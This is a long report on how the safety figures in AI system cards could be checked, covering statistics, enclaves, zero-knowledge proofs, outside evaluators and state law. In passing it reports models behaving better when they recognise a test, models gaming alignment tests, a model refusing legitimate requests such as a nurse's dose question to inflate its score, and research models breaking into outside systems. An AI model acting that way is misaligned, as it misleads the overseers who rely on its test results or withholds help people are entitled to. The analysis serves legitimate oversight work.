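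### Testing whether the new model is safer

On the same prompts and settings, Example-1 gave 48 harmful responses out of 4,950, a rate of 0.97%. Example-2 gave 40. To compare two totals, Miller divides the difference between the rates by its standard error:

*z* = (0.970 − 0.808) / √(0.139² + 0.127²) ≈ 0.86.

A difference usually counts as statistically significant only if *z* reaches 1.96. Two equally safe models would show a difference at least this large by chance about 39% of the time, so the program blocks the claim "safer than its predecessor". Allowing for repeated prompts would weaken the evidence further. The company would need about 53,000 independent responses per model to have the usual 80% chance of detecting a difference this small.

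A paired test might give a different result from the same totals. It compares the two models prompt by prompt, so prompts that are equally difficult for both cancel out. Miller recommends it whenever two models answer the same questions. In one of his examples, the two models' scores have a correlation of 0.5, so pairing halves the variance of the difference (Miller says a third, but his figures give a half).

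Chandrahas's software includes a simple version. For each prompt, the program subtracts one model's number of harmful responses from the other's. It then flips the signs of these differences at random and calculates how often the total is at least as far from zero as the observed total. That share is the *p*-value, and a value below 0.05 usually counts as significant. The table shows three ways the 48 and 40 harmful responses could be spread over the prompts.

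| Where the harmful responses occurred | Prompts on which the models differ | *p*-value |
|---|---|---|
| 40 in common, and Example-1's other eight on eight prompts | 8 | 0.008 |
| 40 in common, and Example-1's other eight on two prompts | 2 | 0.5 |
| None in common, and at most one per prompt | 88 | 0.46 |

In the top row, all eight differences favour the new model, and only two of the 256 possible patterns of signs are that lopsided. The middle row has only two differences, so chance would produce an equally lopsided result half the time. The company can't tell which row applies because it didn't keep Example-1's individual grades. It would have to rerun the old model or drop the sentence.

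Outsiders have the same problem with published scores. Chandrahas reanalysed a table of nine models' scores on MMLU, the multiple-choice benchmark, and had to use an unpaired test because only the overall scores were public. Three of the eight gaps between neighbouring models were not significant after he corrected for all 36 possible comparisons. A paired test would probably have found more of the gaps significant.

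System cards also need a correction for multiple comparisons. If a company compares two equally safe models in 20 policy areas, it should expect one difference to be significant at the 5% level by chance. The program should therefore count every comparison the company made, including those left out of the card.

A failed test of "safer" doesn't show that the models are equally safe. To test for equivalence, *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* fixes in advance how large a difference can be without mattering. Suppose the company had promised that Example-2's harmful rate would be no more than 0.25 points above its predecessor's. If the responses are independent, the 95% interval for the change runs from a fall of 0.53 points to a rise of 0.21, which is within the promised limit. If the four responses to each prompt always agree, the interval extends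 to a rise of 0.58 points, so the test no longer shows that the promise was met.

### When to block and when to warn

A rule should block publication when the card contradicts the record, or when the record contradicts itself. If a hash is wrong, a row is missing or a run is unlisted, nobody can tell what the number describes. These failures are also easy to fix before release, and detecting them rarely requires judgement.

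Warnings suit numbers that are correct but easy to misread. A missing interval should trigger a warning because the program can calculate the interval from the log and print it, and blocking the card would only delay the release. Weak grader checks are harder to classify. A company with no error rates for its grader can still publish an honest count of the grader's labels, but the warning should be prominent because correcting for grader errors could more than halve the harmful rate or raise it by a quarter.

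The limits for some warnings are a matter of choice. One reasonable rule would change the warning about failed runs to a block if counting those runs as harmful would move the score outside its interval. The invented claim would then fail, because its worst-case harmful rate of 1.8% is above 1.31%, the upper end of the widest sampling interval. The company would have to rerun the 50 requests or print both scores.

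Rules can also be wrong, so the company should test the program before relying on it. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* includes two kinds of control that would work here. One compares two samples from the same model, so any reported difference is a false alarm. The other uses cases with a known effect, which for a checker could be records in which somebody has deliberately changed a grade, deleted a row or swapped a hash.

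After the checks, the company could publish something like this: "An automatic grader judged 99.2% of 4,950 responses harmless. Another 50 runs failed. In a separate check, the grader missed 20 of 100 harmful replies. The difference from Example-1 was not statistically significant." This is less impressive than the original sentence, but it is only a few lines long. If the interval appears beside it, none of the 11 rules would block it. The failed runs and the grader's errors would still trigger warnings, but readers can already see both in the new wording.

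### Passing every rule and still misleading

Anthropic acknowledges in its November guidance that researchers have repeatedly found AI tests easy to game. The rules above wouldn't change that, because they only compare a number with its record and don't check the test itself.

The easiest way to inflate the harmless rate is to add easy prompts. Suppose all 40 harmful responses came from 250 difficult prompts, while the other 1,000 prompts were requests that any recent model refuses. The harmless rate on the difficult prompts would be only about 96%. Adding another 3,750 easy prompts would raise the overall rate to 99.8% and narrow the interval, making the result look both better and more precise. A company could do this without intending to mislead, by keeping old prompts after its models had learned to refuse them.

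Developers can guard against this by replacing prompts that have become too easy. Anthropic, for example, added "higher-difficulty assessments" of safeguards to the Claude Opus 4.6 card. *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models* (Keller, Kwegyir-Aggrey and colleagues, 2026), a report from the US standards institute NIST, uses models that estimate the difficulty of each test item. If a program had results from several models, it could use such estimates to warn that most of a test's prompts no longer distinguish one model from another.

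Difficulty estimates can't show what a test leaves out. Messing's example is a toxicity test with no coded hate speech, which would produce precise but incomplete results. Only someone who knows the subject would notice the gap.

A model could also score 100% by refusing everything, including a nurse's question about a safe dose. In its wellbeing guidance, Anthropic therefore asks researchers to count needless refusals as failures, as well as harmful replies. A twelfth rule could require companies to report every harmless rate with the refusal rate on legitimate requests. A company could respond by choosing very easy legitimate requests, but it would at least have to justify both tests.

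The grader check has a similar weakness. If the 100 harmful replies in the check were blatant and those in the test were borderline, the grader would probably miss more than a fifth of the borderline ones. If it missed half, the true harmful rate would be 1.6%. The company should draw the replies for the check from the test itself, but harmful replies are rare there, so it may have to take some from elsewhere to reach 100.

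A company could try several graders before registering its run and choose the most lenient. Averaging over graders limits what it can gain this way. Messing simulated a developer that submits 27 equally good variants to a leaderboard graded by language models and reports only the best. The expected gain was 56 points on the leaderboard's scale with one grader and one prompt wording, and 32 points with three graders and five wordings.

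The hardest problem to detect may be a model that behaves better because it recognises the test. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) reports that Anthropic found signs in 43% of its audit transcripts for Claude Mythos 5.2 that the model treated the situation as a test and let this affect a choice, up from 35% for Mythos 5.1. Anthropic deserves credit for publishing these figures, but cheema objects that it says little about how far, or in which direction, the awareness changed the model's behaviour. If Example-2 recognised the 1,250 prompts as a test and became more careful, every response in the log would be genuine and no rule would detect the problem, but the 99.2% would overstate how safely the model treats real users.

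## Checking a number when weights, prompts or outputs must stay secret

A developer can publish much of a log, including a table of grades from which a program can recompute the score, without publishing the prompts or replies. But the table doesn't show that the replies came from the named model or that the grades are right. Checking this requires the weights, the prompts and the replies, and there are good reasons to keep all three private. Rivals could copy stolen weights, and replies to questions about weapons could help someone build one. Prompts lose much of their value as tests once a developer has seen them, because it may train on them, deliberately or not.

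Developers want to keep their weights secret, and outside testers want to keep their prompts secret. Usually one of them has to take a risk, because either the developer gives the tester its weights or the tester sends its prompts to the developer's servers.

### How remote attestation works

A trusted execution environment (TEE), or enclave, is an isolated area of a computer. The hardware encrypts its memory so that even the machine's owner can't read the contents. Remote attestation lets someone elsewhere verify which software is running inside. Schnabl, Hugenroth and colleagues (2025), in *Attestable Audits*, apply it to safety tests in which the developer and the auditor don't trust each other. In outline, it works like this:

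1. The developer and the auditor agree on the software that the enclave will run. Anyone can rebuild it from the published files and compute its hash.
2. The machine starts the enclave, and a secure chip hashes the firmware and software.
3. The enclave creates a new pair of keys and keeps the private one.
4. The chip signs the hashes and the enclave's public key with its own secret key, which never leaves the chip.
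5. The developer and the auditor check this signature with the chip vendor's public key, then compare the hashes with the ones they expected.
6. If everything matches, the developer encrypts its weights so that only the enclave can open them. The auditor does the same with its prompts and test code.
7. The enclave runs the test, and the chip signs a statement containing the result and the hashes of the model, test code and prompts.

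If the developer swapped in software that secretly copied the prompts, the hashes would not match at step 5 and the auditor would not send the prompts. The statement in step 7 is also harder to fake than a software-only seal such as K-Veritas, because a developer can modify a program that runs on its own computer but can't easily make the chip sign a false hash.

Attestation shows which software ran, but that software can still calculate the number incorrectly. If the test code counts timeouts as refusals, the chip will sign the inflated refusal rate. Someone still has to read the code. Schnabl and colleagues assign this to the auditor and a regulator, who agree on the code and test items beforehand.

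### A prototype with Llama 3.1

The protocol has three stages. In the first, which is optional, the enclave compresses the developer's model to save memory and publishes a signed statement linking the hashes of the two versions. In the second, the enclave runs the audit, releases one overall score and enters the signed statement in a public log. In the third, a user sends a prompt to a model in an enclave, which first checks that the model's hash matches the audited one. Each reply comes with a statement linking it to the model and the audit score. This stage would connect a number in a system card to the model a customer is using.

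Schnabl and colleagues built a prototype on Amazon's Nitro Enclaves, using the eight-billion-parameter version of Llama 3.1. They ran 500 prompts from each of three benchmarks, covering general knowledge, summarisation and toxic replies. They reported that this cost 2.2 times as much as using ordinary processors (CPUs) and 21.7 times as much as using GPUs.

The second figure, 21.7, understates the cost of the enclave because it compares the GPU with CPUs running without an enclave. The price table lists $5.80 per 100,000 tokens in the enclave, $2.61 on CPUs without an enclave and $0.12 on a GPU, so the enclave cost about 48 times as much as the GPU. Speed was a bigger problem than price. The enclave produced 1.84 tokens per second, compared with 202 on the GPU. Generating 5,000 replies of 300 tokens each in the enclave would cost about $87 but take more than nine days on one machine.

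The model also had to be compressed to 4 bits per weight to fit. It scored 51.4% on the knowledge test, while the uncompressed model, which ran on the GPU with a larger context size, scored 58.9%. The rates of toxic output were much closer, at 2.4% and 2.6%, but they differ by only one reply in 500 prompts. A signed statement can prove that the compressed model came from the uncompressed one, but not that the two are equally safe.

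The prototype also shows why an enclave should release more than just an overall score. Leaving out unparsable replies raises the score from 51.4% to 57.4%. Counts for each outcome would let readers calculate both figures without revealing any prompts or replies.

Schnabl and colleagues expected enclaves on GPUs to reduce the overhead to as little as five times, though they noted that such enclaves could not yet span several GPUs. The think tank Pour Demain has since tested GLM-5.1, a model with about 744 billion parameters, in a secure environment with eight GPUs. *Auditing a frontier model without seeing its weights* (McCann-Sayles and Verma, 2026), which describes the test, puts the usual overhead of GPU enclaves at only 5–7%. The overhead rose to 33–38% when the testers also recorded the model's internal activity, because this required much more encrypted traffic between the GPUs and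 the CPU. McCann-Sayles and Verma write for Tinfoil, whose enclave service Pour Demain used, so an independent measurement would be useful.

Current enclaves are typically unsuitable for models whose weights take up several terabytes, according to *AViD Workshop 2026* (2026), a summary of a May workshop held by the research groups FAR.AI and the Center for AI Safety. The eight NVIDIA H200 GPUs in Pour Demain's test have about 1.1 terabytes of memory in total.

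### The double-blind pilot

In August 2026, Google DeepMind announced a test in which neither side saw the other's secrets. *Piloting the world's first double-blind AI evaluations* (Isaac, Messing and Lum, 2026) calls it the first such test of a proprietary "frontier class" model. That description is generous, because the model was Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, a small model whose card (Google, *Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite Model Card*, 2025) was already more than a year old.

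OpenMined's *PySyft used for first double-blind evaluation of a proprietary, frontier-class AI model* describes how two organisations tested a Google DeepMind model without seeing its weights. Google DeepMind could see neither the prompts nor the replies. AVERI, a research institute for AI verification, went first, with prompts from the benchmark organisation MLCommons. Singapore's AI Safety Institute followed with its own prompts. OpenMined, a nonprofit, supplied PySyft, the software that coordinated the exchange.

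The technical report, *Double Blind Evals* (2026), describes AVERI's test in more detail. The prompts came from a reserve set for AILuminate, MLCommons' safety benchmark, and no model had ever processed them. They covered weapons, cyberattacks, hate speech, self-harm and violent crime. Google loaded the weights into an enclave with one NVIDIA H100 GPU. AVERI encrypted the prompts and decrypted the replies, which its staff then graded.

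Human graders are a sensible choice for borderline replies, but using them meant grading outside the enclave. Attestation can help show where the replies came from, but outsiders have to trust AVERI for any score based on them. In Schnabl and colleagues' protocol, the enclave also calculates the score, which requires an automatic grader.

The main result is that the procedure worked with real secrets. In 2024, Anthropic and UK AISI had tried PySyft only on the old open model GPT-2 and part of a biology dataset, both public. But neither Google DeepMind's announcement nor OpenMined's gives a safety score for Gemini, so the announcements are evidence only about the method.

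The announcements also don't show that the tested model is the one users get. Google may well have loaded the same weights it serves, but someone using Gemini through an app or the API has no signed statement to compare with the one from the test. To provide one, the pilot would have needed something like the third stage of Attestable Audits. Even with identical weights, the public product could have a different system prompt or additional filters.

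Google also owned the model and the cloud on which the test ran. The testers had to trust NVIDIA's chips and Google's enclave system, though they didn't have to rely on Google's promise not to look at their prompts. *AViD Workshop 2026* warns that enclaves typically offer limited protection against sophisticated physical attacks, and a developer that runs its own data centre has the physical access needed for one. Google seems unlikely to attack its own hardware to read safety prompts, but a government testing a foreign company's model might reasonably worry more.

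The benefit for MLCommons is that it may be able to reuse the prompts. An ordinary API test would also have given a clean result the first time, because no earlier model could have trained on these prompts. But after an API test, MLCommons would have had to rely on Google's contracts and no-logging rules to keep the prompts out of future training.

### Zero-knowledge proofs

A zero-knowledge proof shows that a statement is true without revealing the secret behind it. A developer can use one to show that weights with a particular fingerprint produced a particular reply. The developer publishes the fingerprint once, then supplies a proof with each reply. Anyone can check the proof against the fingerprint without seeing the weights or trusting a chip vendor.

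Such a check can take much less work than running the model again. A language model mostly multiplies matrices, which are grids of numbers. Suppose somebody claims that *A* × *B* = *C*. Instead of repeating the multiplication, a checker can choose a random list of numbers *r* and test whether

*A*(*Br*) = *Cr*.

For grids with *n* rows and columns, this takes about 3*n*² multiplications instead of *n*³. If *C* is wrong, a random *r* will almost certainly expose the error. A zero-knowledge proof also has to hide the weights and cover every step of the model, which is why proofs are much harder to produce than to check.

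Until recently, these proofs were too slow to use on large models. Anthropic's *Progress on provable inference for large language models* (2026) introduced FlashProve, an open-source prototype built with outside researchers. Anthropic tested it on Llama 4 Maverick, an open model with 400 billion parameters, about 17 billion of them active for any one token. Constantin (2026), in *Anthropic’s FlashProve can prove which AI model really answered you*, reports that the only earlier proof for this model took 14.3 hours per 1,000 tokens; FlashProve takes about nine seconds.

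Pogorelec (2026), in *Anthropic open-sources FlashProve, its provable inference prototype for MoE models*, gives the main costs:

- **Setup:** about 39 minutes per model, enough for roughly 16 million requests
- **Producing proofs:** about 110 tokens per second on one H100
- **Size:** 18.78 MB for a request of 1,024 tokens
- **Checking:** about 17 seconds on 24 processor threads, or 21 seconds on one
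- **Overhead:** 72 to 94 times the GPU time of running the model normally

For a test with 5,000 requests of this length, one H100 would need about 13 hours to produce the proofs, which would take up 94 GB. A checker running 24 single-thread checks at once could finish in about an hour and a quarter. This is practical for a published safety number. An agent test with 100 times as many tokens would need about 54 days on one GPU, so a developer would have to use many GPUs or prove only a random sample.

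Anthropic calls this "intermediate progress". Its team proved key properties of the protocol in Lean, a language for computer-checked mathematics. But Pogorelec notes that Anthropic doesn't promise that the paper, the Lean version and the running code match, so someone has to compare them by hand. noze's *Zero-knowledge proofs over inference* describes a rival system from the start-up Attestable. In August the system was limited to 16,000 tokens, too few for many agent tests, and had to round numbers in the model's matrix multiplications to integers.

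FlashProve's proofs would settle only part of a dispute about a safety number. The developer still sees the prompts because it runs the model. The person checking a reply also has to see it, which is a problem if the reply contains instructions for a weapon. The proofs don't cover a separate filter around the model or show that the developer counted every bad reply. If the grader is also a language model, a second proof could show that the grader gave the stated grade.

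The technique is better suited to linking a test to the released product. An evaluator could record the fingerprint of the model it tested, and users could later check the product's replies against that fingerprint.

### Publishing a hash now and the evidence later

Audrey Tang, a former digital minister of Taiwan, proposed combining several of these methods in August 2026. In *safety cases we can check together*, Tang points out that "Model 4.5" today and "Model 4.5" tomorrow might be different models, and that outsiders can't tell whether a test transcript is complete. Makers of operating systems have a better norm, in which each component has a hash that identifies it. Tang suggests three steps for AI models:

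1. The developer puts a hash of each deployed snapshot in the model's ID and makes it possible to replay the model's replies exactly.
2. It records the tests for the system card in a TEE, with complete transcripts, hashes of the inputs and an attestation.
3. It places an identical copy of the deployed model in escrow and commits in advance to a schedule for releasing it. People could then check the hash and the transcripts themselves.

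The escrowed model could be released, for example, once public models exceed it on every risk the developer tracks. Until then, zero-knowledge proofs could show that the escrowed model produced particular outputs.

The first step takes little effort and would be useful even without the others, such as in a dispute like the one over Llama 4. But a hash of the weights doesn't change when a developer updates a filter or system prompt, so the ID should include a second hash that covers the filters and system prompt.

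The third step would deter fraud, since a developer would know that somebody might later replay the test. It wouldn't help anyone decide on release day whether to trust the model. A replay years later could fail for innocent reasons, such as a change of hardware. The escrow would also have to include any other models the test used, such as a simulated user or a model grader.

Someone would have to decide when public models had overtaken the hidden one on every tracked risk. Even then, developers might resist because old weights could reveal how they build newer models. Tang's short post doesn't name an escrow holder or address these objections. A developer could still adopt the first two steps while others worked on the third.

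### Letting a few people see the evidence

The oldest solution is to show the evidence to someone trustworthy. Tiered disclosure gives different people access to different amounts of it. For the 60% figure, Anthropic could publish the counts, settings and hashes, let approved researchers read a sample of conversations, and let one outside evaluator read everything.

A hash tree, the structure used in public logs, makes sampling harder to manipulate. Suppose a developer publishes the root of a tree covering 5,000 transcripts and their grades. An auditor picks 150 at random, and the developer reveals only those, with proof that each was in the original tree. If 2% of the grades were wrong, the auditor would have about a 5% chance of missing all of them (0.98 to the power of 150). The developer should add a random string to each transcript before hashing it. Otherwise, someone could guess the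 text of a hidden transcript and use the hash to confirm the guess.

METR has done this kind of work at Anthropic for more than a year. For METR's 2025 review of a risk report, Anthropic provided unredacted internal documents, written answers and interviews with key employees. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (October 2026) announced that a METR team would have "employee-like access". Anthropic said it couldn't publish everything relevant to safety because some of it was commercially sensitive or could help malicious actors.

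*Anthropic дозволяє незалежним дослідникам зазирнути «під капот» з доступом на рівні співробітників* (Сизов, 2026) describes the terms of METR's employee-level access to Anthropic. Six METR researchers have company laptops, office space and access to internal tools. Anthropic can't veto publication, but it can require METR to redact information in narrow categories agreed in advance, such as customer data and details of model architecture. METR may say publicly whether it thinks a redaction was justified. These terms restrict Anthropic more than those for METR's review of the August risk report, which allowed it to redact any non-public information.

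The right to comment matters because readers can't judge redacted evidence themselves, as was the case with METR's October study.

OpenAI's arrangements are more limited. It signed agreements with four outside groups in November. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes one of these agreements, under which six people will spend four months at OpenAI studying whether models try to subvert their developers' control. In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, Mowshowitz (2026) welcomes the choice of groups but argues that the agreements fall short of the employee-level access that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, pledged in September.

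Under one of its conditions, Apollo can't publish what it learns from talking to OpenAI employees unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. If an engineer mentioned that a published refusal rate came from an older snapshot, Apollo might have to leave that out. With a sealed log that included the snapshot's hash, Apollo could establish it independently.

### How independent the evaluators are

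Gyges (2026) argues in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* that it is not, because METR has too few staff, Anthropic can revoke its authority, and its people are too close to the company. METR discloses that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and that it works in a research centre that also hosts some of them. These are fair concerns, especially the power to revoke access. But METR has published findings inconvenient for Anthropic, as in its review of the August risk report.

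More than 100 people, including Geoffrey Hinton and Stuart Russell, signed AI Evaluator Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026). They want evaluators to have full editorial control, the same access as highly privileged employees, and protection from retaliation. They also say evaluators should not accept payment that depends on their findings or do other significant business with the company they evaluate. They want redactions to be limited in time and scope, which would have an effect similar to Tang's scheduled release.

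On the day the letter appeared, Anthropic announced in *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026) that it and the consulting firm Accenture each expected to invest at least $1 billion in evaluation capacity over five years. Accenture also helps businesses deploy AI. To judge whether the partnership meets the letter's conditions, readers would need to know how much of that work depends on Anthropic.

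An evaluator with deep access can also become a target for theft, and every additional group with access to secrets is another place they could leak from. METR reported two security incidents in 2026. In one, attackers stole an API key for public models, though METR believes they obtained no sensitive information.

So far, embedded evaluators have concentrated on questions such as whether AI is speeding up research or whether models are evading control. None of the projects described above audits the hundreds of ordinary safety numbers in a system card. Still, such numbers would be well suited to the approach in Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026), which is to try to verify or falsify the developer's own safety claims. An evaluator could run the automatic checks on the private logs, read a sample of transcripts and publish the results.

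### Comparing the costs and the trust required

Having people check a number takes more work than running a program, but less than one might expect. According to Bot Mutiny, METR's study of research speed at Anthropic took the equivalent of two and a half full-time staff for eleven weeks, or about half a person-year. METR took no payment, though Anthropic supplied free tokens. Checking one number based on about 50 conversations would take far less time.

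| Route | What stays hidden, and from whom | Whom one must still trust | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attestable Audits prototype | Weights from the auditor; test from the developer | Amazon, and whoever approved the test code | About 48 times GPU inference |
| Double-blind pilot | Weights from the testers; prompts and replies from Google | NVIDIA, Google's cloud and the testers' grading | Not given in the announcements; 5–7% extra is typical for GPU enclaves |
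| FlashProve | Weights from everyone outside the developer | The proof software, and the developer for completeness | 72–94 times GPU inference |
| Tang's proposal | Weights and transcripts from the public, until release | TEE vendor and escrow holder | No estimate |
| Embedded evaluators | Evidence from the public | The evaluators, and the developer to show them everything | About half a person-year for one large study |

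An outside evaluator who could read the log would probably be the best choice for checking the 60% figure. There are few conversations, they contain little that would help an attacker, and judging them takes expertise. An enclave makes more sense for a government's secret test of biological weapons knowledge, because it lets the government keep the questions from the developer. The government's own experts could grade the replies, as AVERI's staff did.

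## Who could require the records and who would check them

No law yet makes developers attach an evidence record to each safety number, but an Illinois law that takes effect on January 1, 2027 comes close. California, New York and the European Union also have rules about what the largest developers must disclose. The rules differ mainly in whether anyone has to check the results.

### What the state laws require

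Since January 2026, California's *Business and Professions Code section 22757.12*, part of SB 53, has required large developers to publish summaries of their catastrophic-risk assessments, and the results, before or when they release a new model. They can put the summaries in a system card. A developer counts as large if it has trained a model with more than 10²⁶ computing operations and had revenue above $500 million in the previous year.

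These duties cover only the part of a typical card that deals with catastrophic risk. A catastrophic risk is one that could contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. The incident must involve a weapon of mass destruction, a largely unsupervised model committing a cyberattack or serious crime, or a model escaping control. A test of bioweapons knowledge would be covered, but Anthropic's 60% figure on suicide and self-harm would not. OpenAI's 91.5% refusal rate in cyber jailbreak tests is a borderline case, because a jailbreak usually involves a person asking for help rather than a model acting alone.

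California bans developers from making materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, unless the statements were reasonable and made in good faith. This exception is hard to apply without evidence of what the developer knew. A sealed log could supply some of that evidence, and an honest developer could use it to show that a mistaken number matched the grades available at the time.

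The rule on keeping evidence is weaker. A developer that redacts a published document must keep the redacted material for five years. But the rule doesn't cover raw outputs, such as transcripts, that were never in the document, so a developer could delete them the day after release without breaking it.

The New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* imposes the same duties from January 1, 2027. Its findings call for "mandatory, standardized, and objective disclosures", but it sets no standard format. It does create an office in the state's Department of Financial Services that may consider further reporting or publication requirements. The office could probably use this power to require evidence records without a new act.

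According to National Law Review, an earlier version of the act also banned misleading omissions, but the final text does not mention omissions. Most faults in system cards are omissions. For example, a card that reports a 99% refusal rate and leaves out 50 failed runs contains no false statement, though a court might still find it misleading.

### Illinois and its machine-readable summaries

The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (SB 315) requires large developers to provide their summaries "in a machine-readable format to facilitate verification of model claims" and, from 2028, to hire an independent auditor every year.

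The format rule is one sentence long and doesn't specify a schema. Since software can extract text from a PDF, a developer might argue that its existing system card already complies. That interpretation would make the rule nearly pointless, but nothing in the act clearly excludes it. The rule also applies to summaries, not to the logs behind them, so a program could read a file containing only "bioweapons assessment: low risk" but couldn't verify the claim.

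Lawyers disagree about when the transparency reports would start. McDermott's *Illinois advances frontier AI transparency and audit requirements* (2026), written before the governor signed the bill, gives 2028 for both the reports and the audits. But the act applies that date only to the audits and the safety framework, a document describing how the developer manages catastrophic risk, so the reports would start in 2027. The confusion may arise because the reports must summarise assessments made under the framework.

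The audit covers compliance with the whole section on frameworks and reports, which also bans false statements. A careful auditor therefore has good reason to compare the numbers with the logs, and the act gives auditors access to all materials reasonably necessary for the job. An auditor could still read the requirement narrowly and confirm only that the developer published its summaries.

Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) notes that neither California nor New York requires independent audits. Illinois will let developers comply with a federal regime instead of its own law, but Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026) says the federal regime would also have to include audits.

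### The EU code, the White House accord and voluntary guidance

The EU's voluntary General-Purpose AI Code of Practice calls for more evidence than the state laws do, but most of it is not made public. In the version published in July 2025, signatories with the most capable models agree to send the European Commission's AI Office a report on each of those models. The report includes test results, the scoring method and at least five random samples of inputs and outputs from each relevant test.

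Five samples can show what a test looks like, but they are too few to confirm a rate. A model that fails 5% of the time will pass all five about 77% of the time. The AI Office can ask for more samples. The code also provides for outside evaluators, but *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) notes that it calls for "appropriate" access without defining the term.

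| Rules | Results to publish | Evidence to keep | Accuracy | Outside check | Machine-readable format |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| California | Summaries | Redacted material, five years | Ban on false or misleading statements | Not required | No |
| New York | Summaries | Redacted material, five years | Same ban | Not required | No, but the new office might add one |
| Illinois | Summaries | Same, plus the audit report while the model is deployed and for five more years | Same ban | Annual audit from 2028 | Yes, but no schema |
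| EU code | Full report to the regulator; public summary where necessary | Documentation, ten years | Methods and scoring explained to the regulator | Outside evaluators in many cases | No |

Reuters reported in December 2026 that Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX had agreed to hire outside auditors by December 31. The deadline implements a voluntary White House accord from September. Minimum standards for internal controls are due by January 31, so the companies may have to choose their auditors before they know what the controls must include. Standards that required companies to keep test logs would fill the largest gap in the state laws.

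Official guidance could supply the missing format. NIST has drafted AI 800-2, a guide to automated evaluations, and its Center for AI Standards and Innovation has a template for evaluation reports. The Canadian Artificial Intelligence Safety Institute expects evaluators to use such templates more often but wants the templates to stay flexible. A template filled in by hand would probably help only modestly, as the conference checklists did.

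Such guidance is voluntary, but it could become binding indirectly. All three state laws require a large developer to describe in its framework how it approaches national standards, and to comply with that framework. If a developer promised in its framework to keep an evidence record for every risk assessment, it could be fined for breaking that promise.

Congress has considered going further. The VET AI Act, a US Senate bill, would have NIST identify voluntary standards for "documentation, disclosure, and provenance communications to external parties". A House bill introduced in July would require testing, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Frontier Risk Oversight, National Transparency, Independent Evaluation, and Reporting Act* (2026).

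### Choosing a checker

A developer's release team is the least expensive checker and the only one that can easily read every log before publication. It could have caught the impossible 89.00% refusal rate and the wrong labels that Anthropic later corrected. But the team works for the company, usually to a deadline, and outsiders can't tell how thoroughly it checked.

Auditors are better placed to provide that assurance. The Illinois General Assembly allows developers to restrict note-taking and copying, and to require auditors to work on the premises. These limits would hinder a person studying transcripts at length but hardly affect a program. An auditor could bring the checking software, run it on the developer's machines and leave with a list of failures.

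An auditor could check a random sample rather than every number. If 15 of a card's 300 numbers don't match their logs, checking 30 at random gives about an 80% chance of finding at least one mismatch. As with transcripts, the auditor should choose the sample only after the developer has sealed the records.

Auditors have their own incentives, since the developer selects and pays them. Illinois bars any financial interest between the two parties and any payment that depends on the findings. But it doesn't define "financial interest", so it is unclear whether the term covers free model access or a joint investment like the one Anthropic and Accenture announced. Brundage, in *The Launch of AVERI*, worries about auditors "churning out zillions of low-grade audits" to meet deadlines and make money. Several developers have offered free API credits to AVERI, which he cofounded, though he says no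 single donor provides most of its funding.

Brundage suggests an overseer modelled on the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board, which the US Congress created to audit financial auditors after scandals such as Enron's. An AI version could repeat a sample of each auditor's checks, which would be much easier with sealed logs than with interviews and notes. The AI Evaluator Forum already has a first standard, AEF-1, which AVERI staff helped to write. Brundage calls it an early "bronze standard" and wants something more detailed.

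Regulators are less suited to checking individual numbers. In Illinois, the emergency management and homeland security agency has this job, and it may have few people who can interpret a language model's test logs. It could hire more, since it can charge developers for its costs. But it will normally receive only a redacted copy of the audit report, so it would be checking the auditor's conclusions rather than the evidence.

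In New York and Illinois, the state attorney general can seek up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. For a company just above the revenue threshold, $1 million is 0.2% of annual revenue, so the publicity might hurt more than the fine.

Secret official checks also do little for public trust. *Secret US AI evaluation framework has been partly revealed* (Marcus, 2026) describes a federal framework for deciding which models developers can release. The government disclosed 132 pages of records after the group Protect Democracy sued, but Marcus says almost nobody knows what the framework contains.

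A public registry could do the simplest checks without special access. It could reject records with missing fields, recompute rates from published grades and flag numbers that changed between cards. New York and Illinois already plan to publish lists of the large developers that have filed disclosure statements, and linking each entry to the developer's records would be a small change. A registry couldn't confirm that private transcripts exist, but it could hold their hashes for an auditor to check.

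Journalists could use the registry too. They now mostly test products themselves, as NPR did with its three invented voters, or wait for a company to admit a problem. Holz observes in *Who checks what AI can do?* that when OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta disclosed that research models had broken into other organisations' systems, outsiders could not discover, reproduce or verify what had happened. Taylor (2026) wants public, standardised testing tools to narrow this gap, in *AI Systems Are Getting More Powerful*. With public records, a reporter could run such a tool on a new card the day it came out. Reporters would concentrate on dramatic errors, so they couldn't replace an auditor who samples at random.

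The best arrangement is probably for developers to run the program on every number, auditors to rerun it on a random sample, and a registry to publish whatever isn't secret. Regulators could then concentrate on developers that refuse to take part.

### Whether mandatory records would come too early

Cotra thinks the debate about auditing has the wrong starting point. She points out that there are no settled tests for loss of control, and that a model may do well on alignment tests because training taught it to game them. Companies' claims about the risk of loss of control are also too vague to verify or disprove. She would rather have outside researchers investigate the main questions and publish as much evidence as they can.

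Her argument is strong for claims such as "the risk of loss of control is low", where an audit would mostly compare one group's judgement with another's. It is much weaker for a refusal rate, which a program can recompute even if people disagree about what the rate means. Her objection still has some force here because few people are qualified to read test logs, and any time they spend in 2028 confirming that 99.2% was rounded correctly will leave less for the questions that worry her. This is less of a problem when a check requires less human work.

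Timing is another limit. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that testing the final version of a model could not have caught the Hugging Face break-in, which arose much earlier in development. Records tied to system cards would miss such incidents too, unless they also covered tests run before a model's first internal use.

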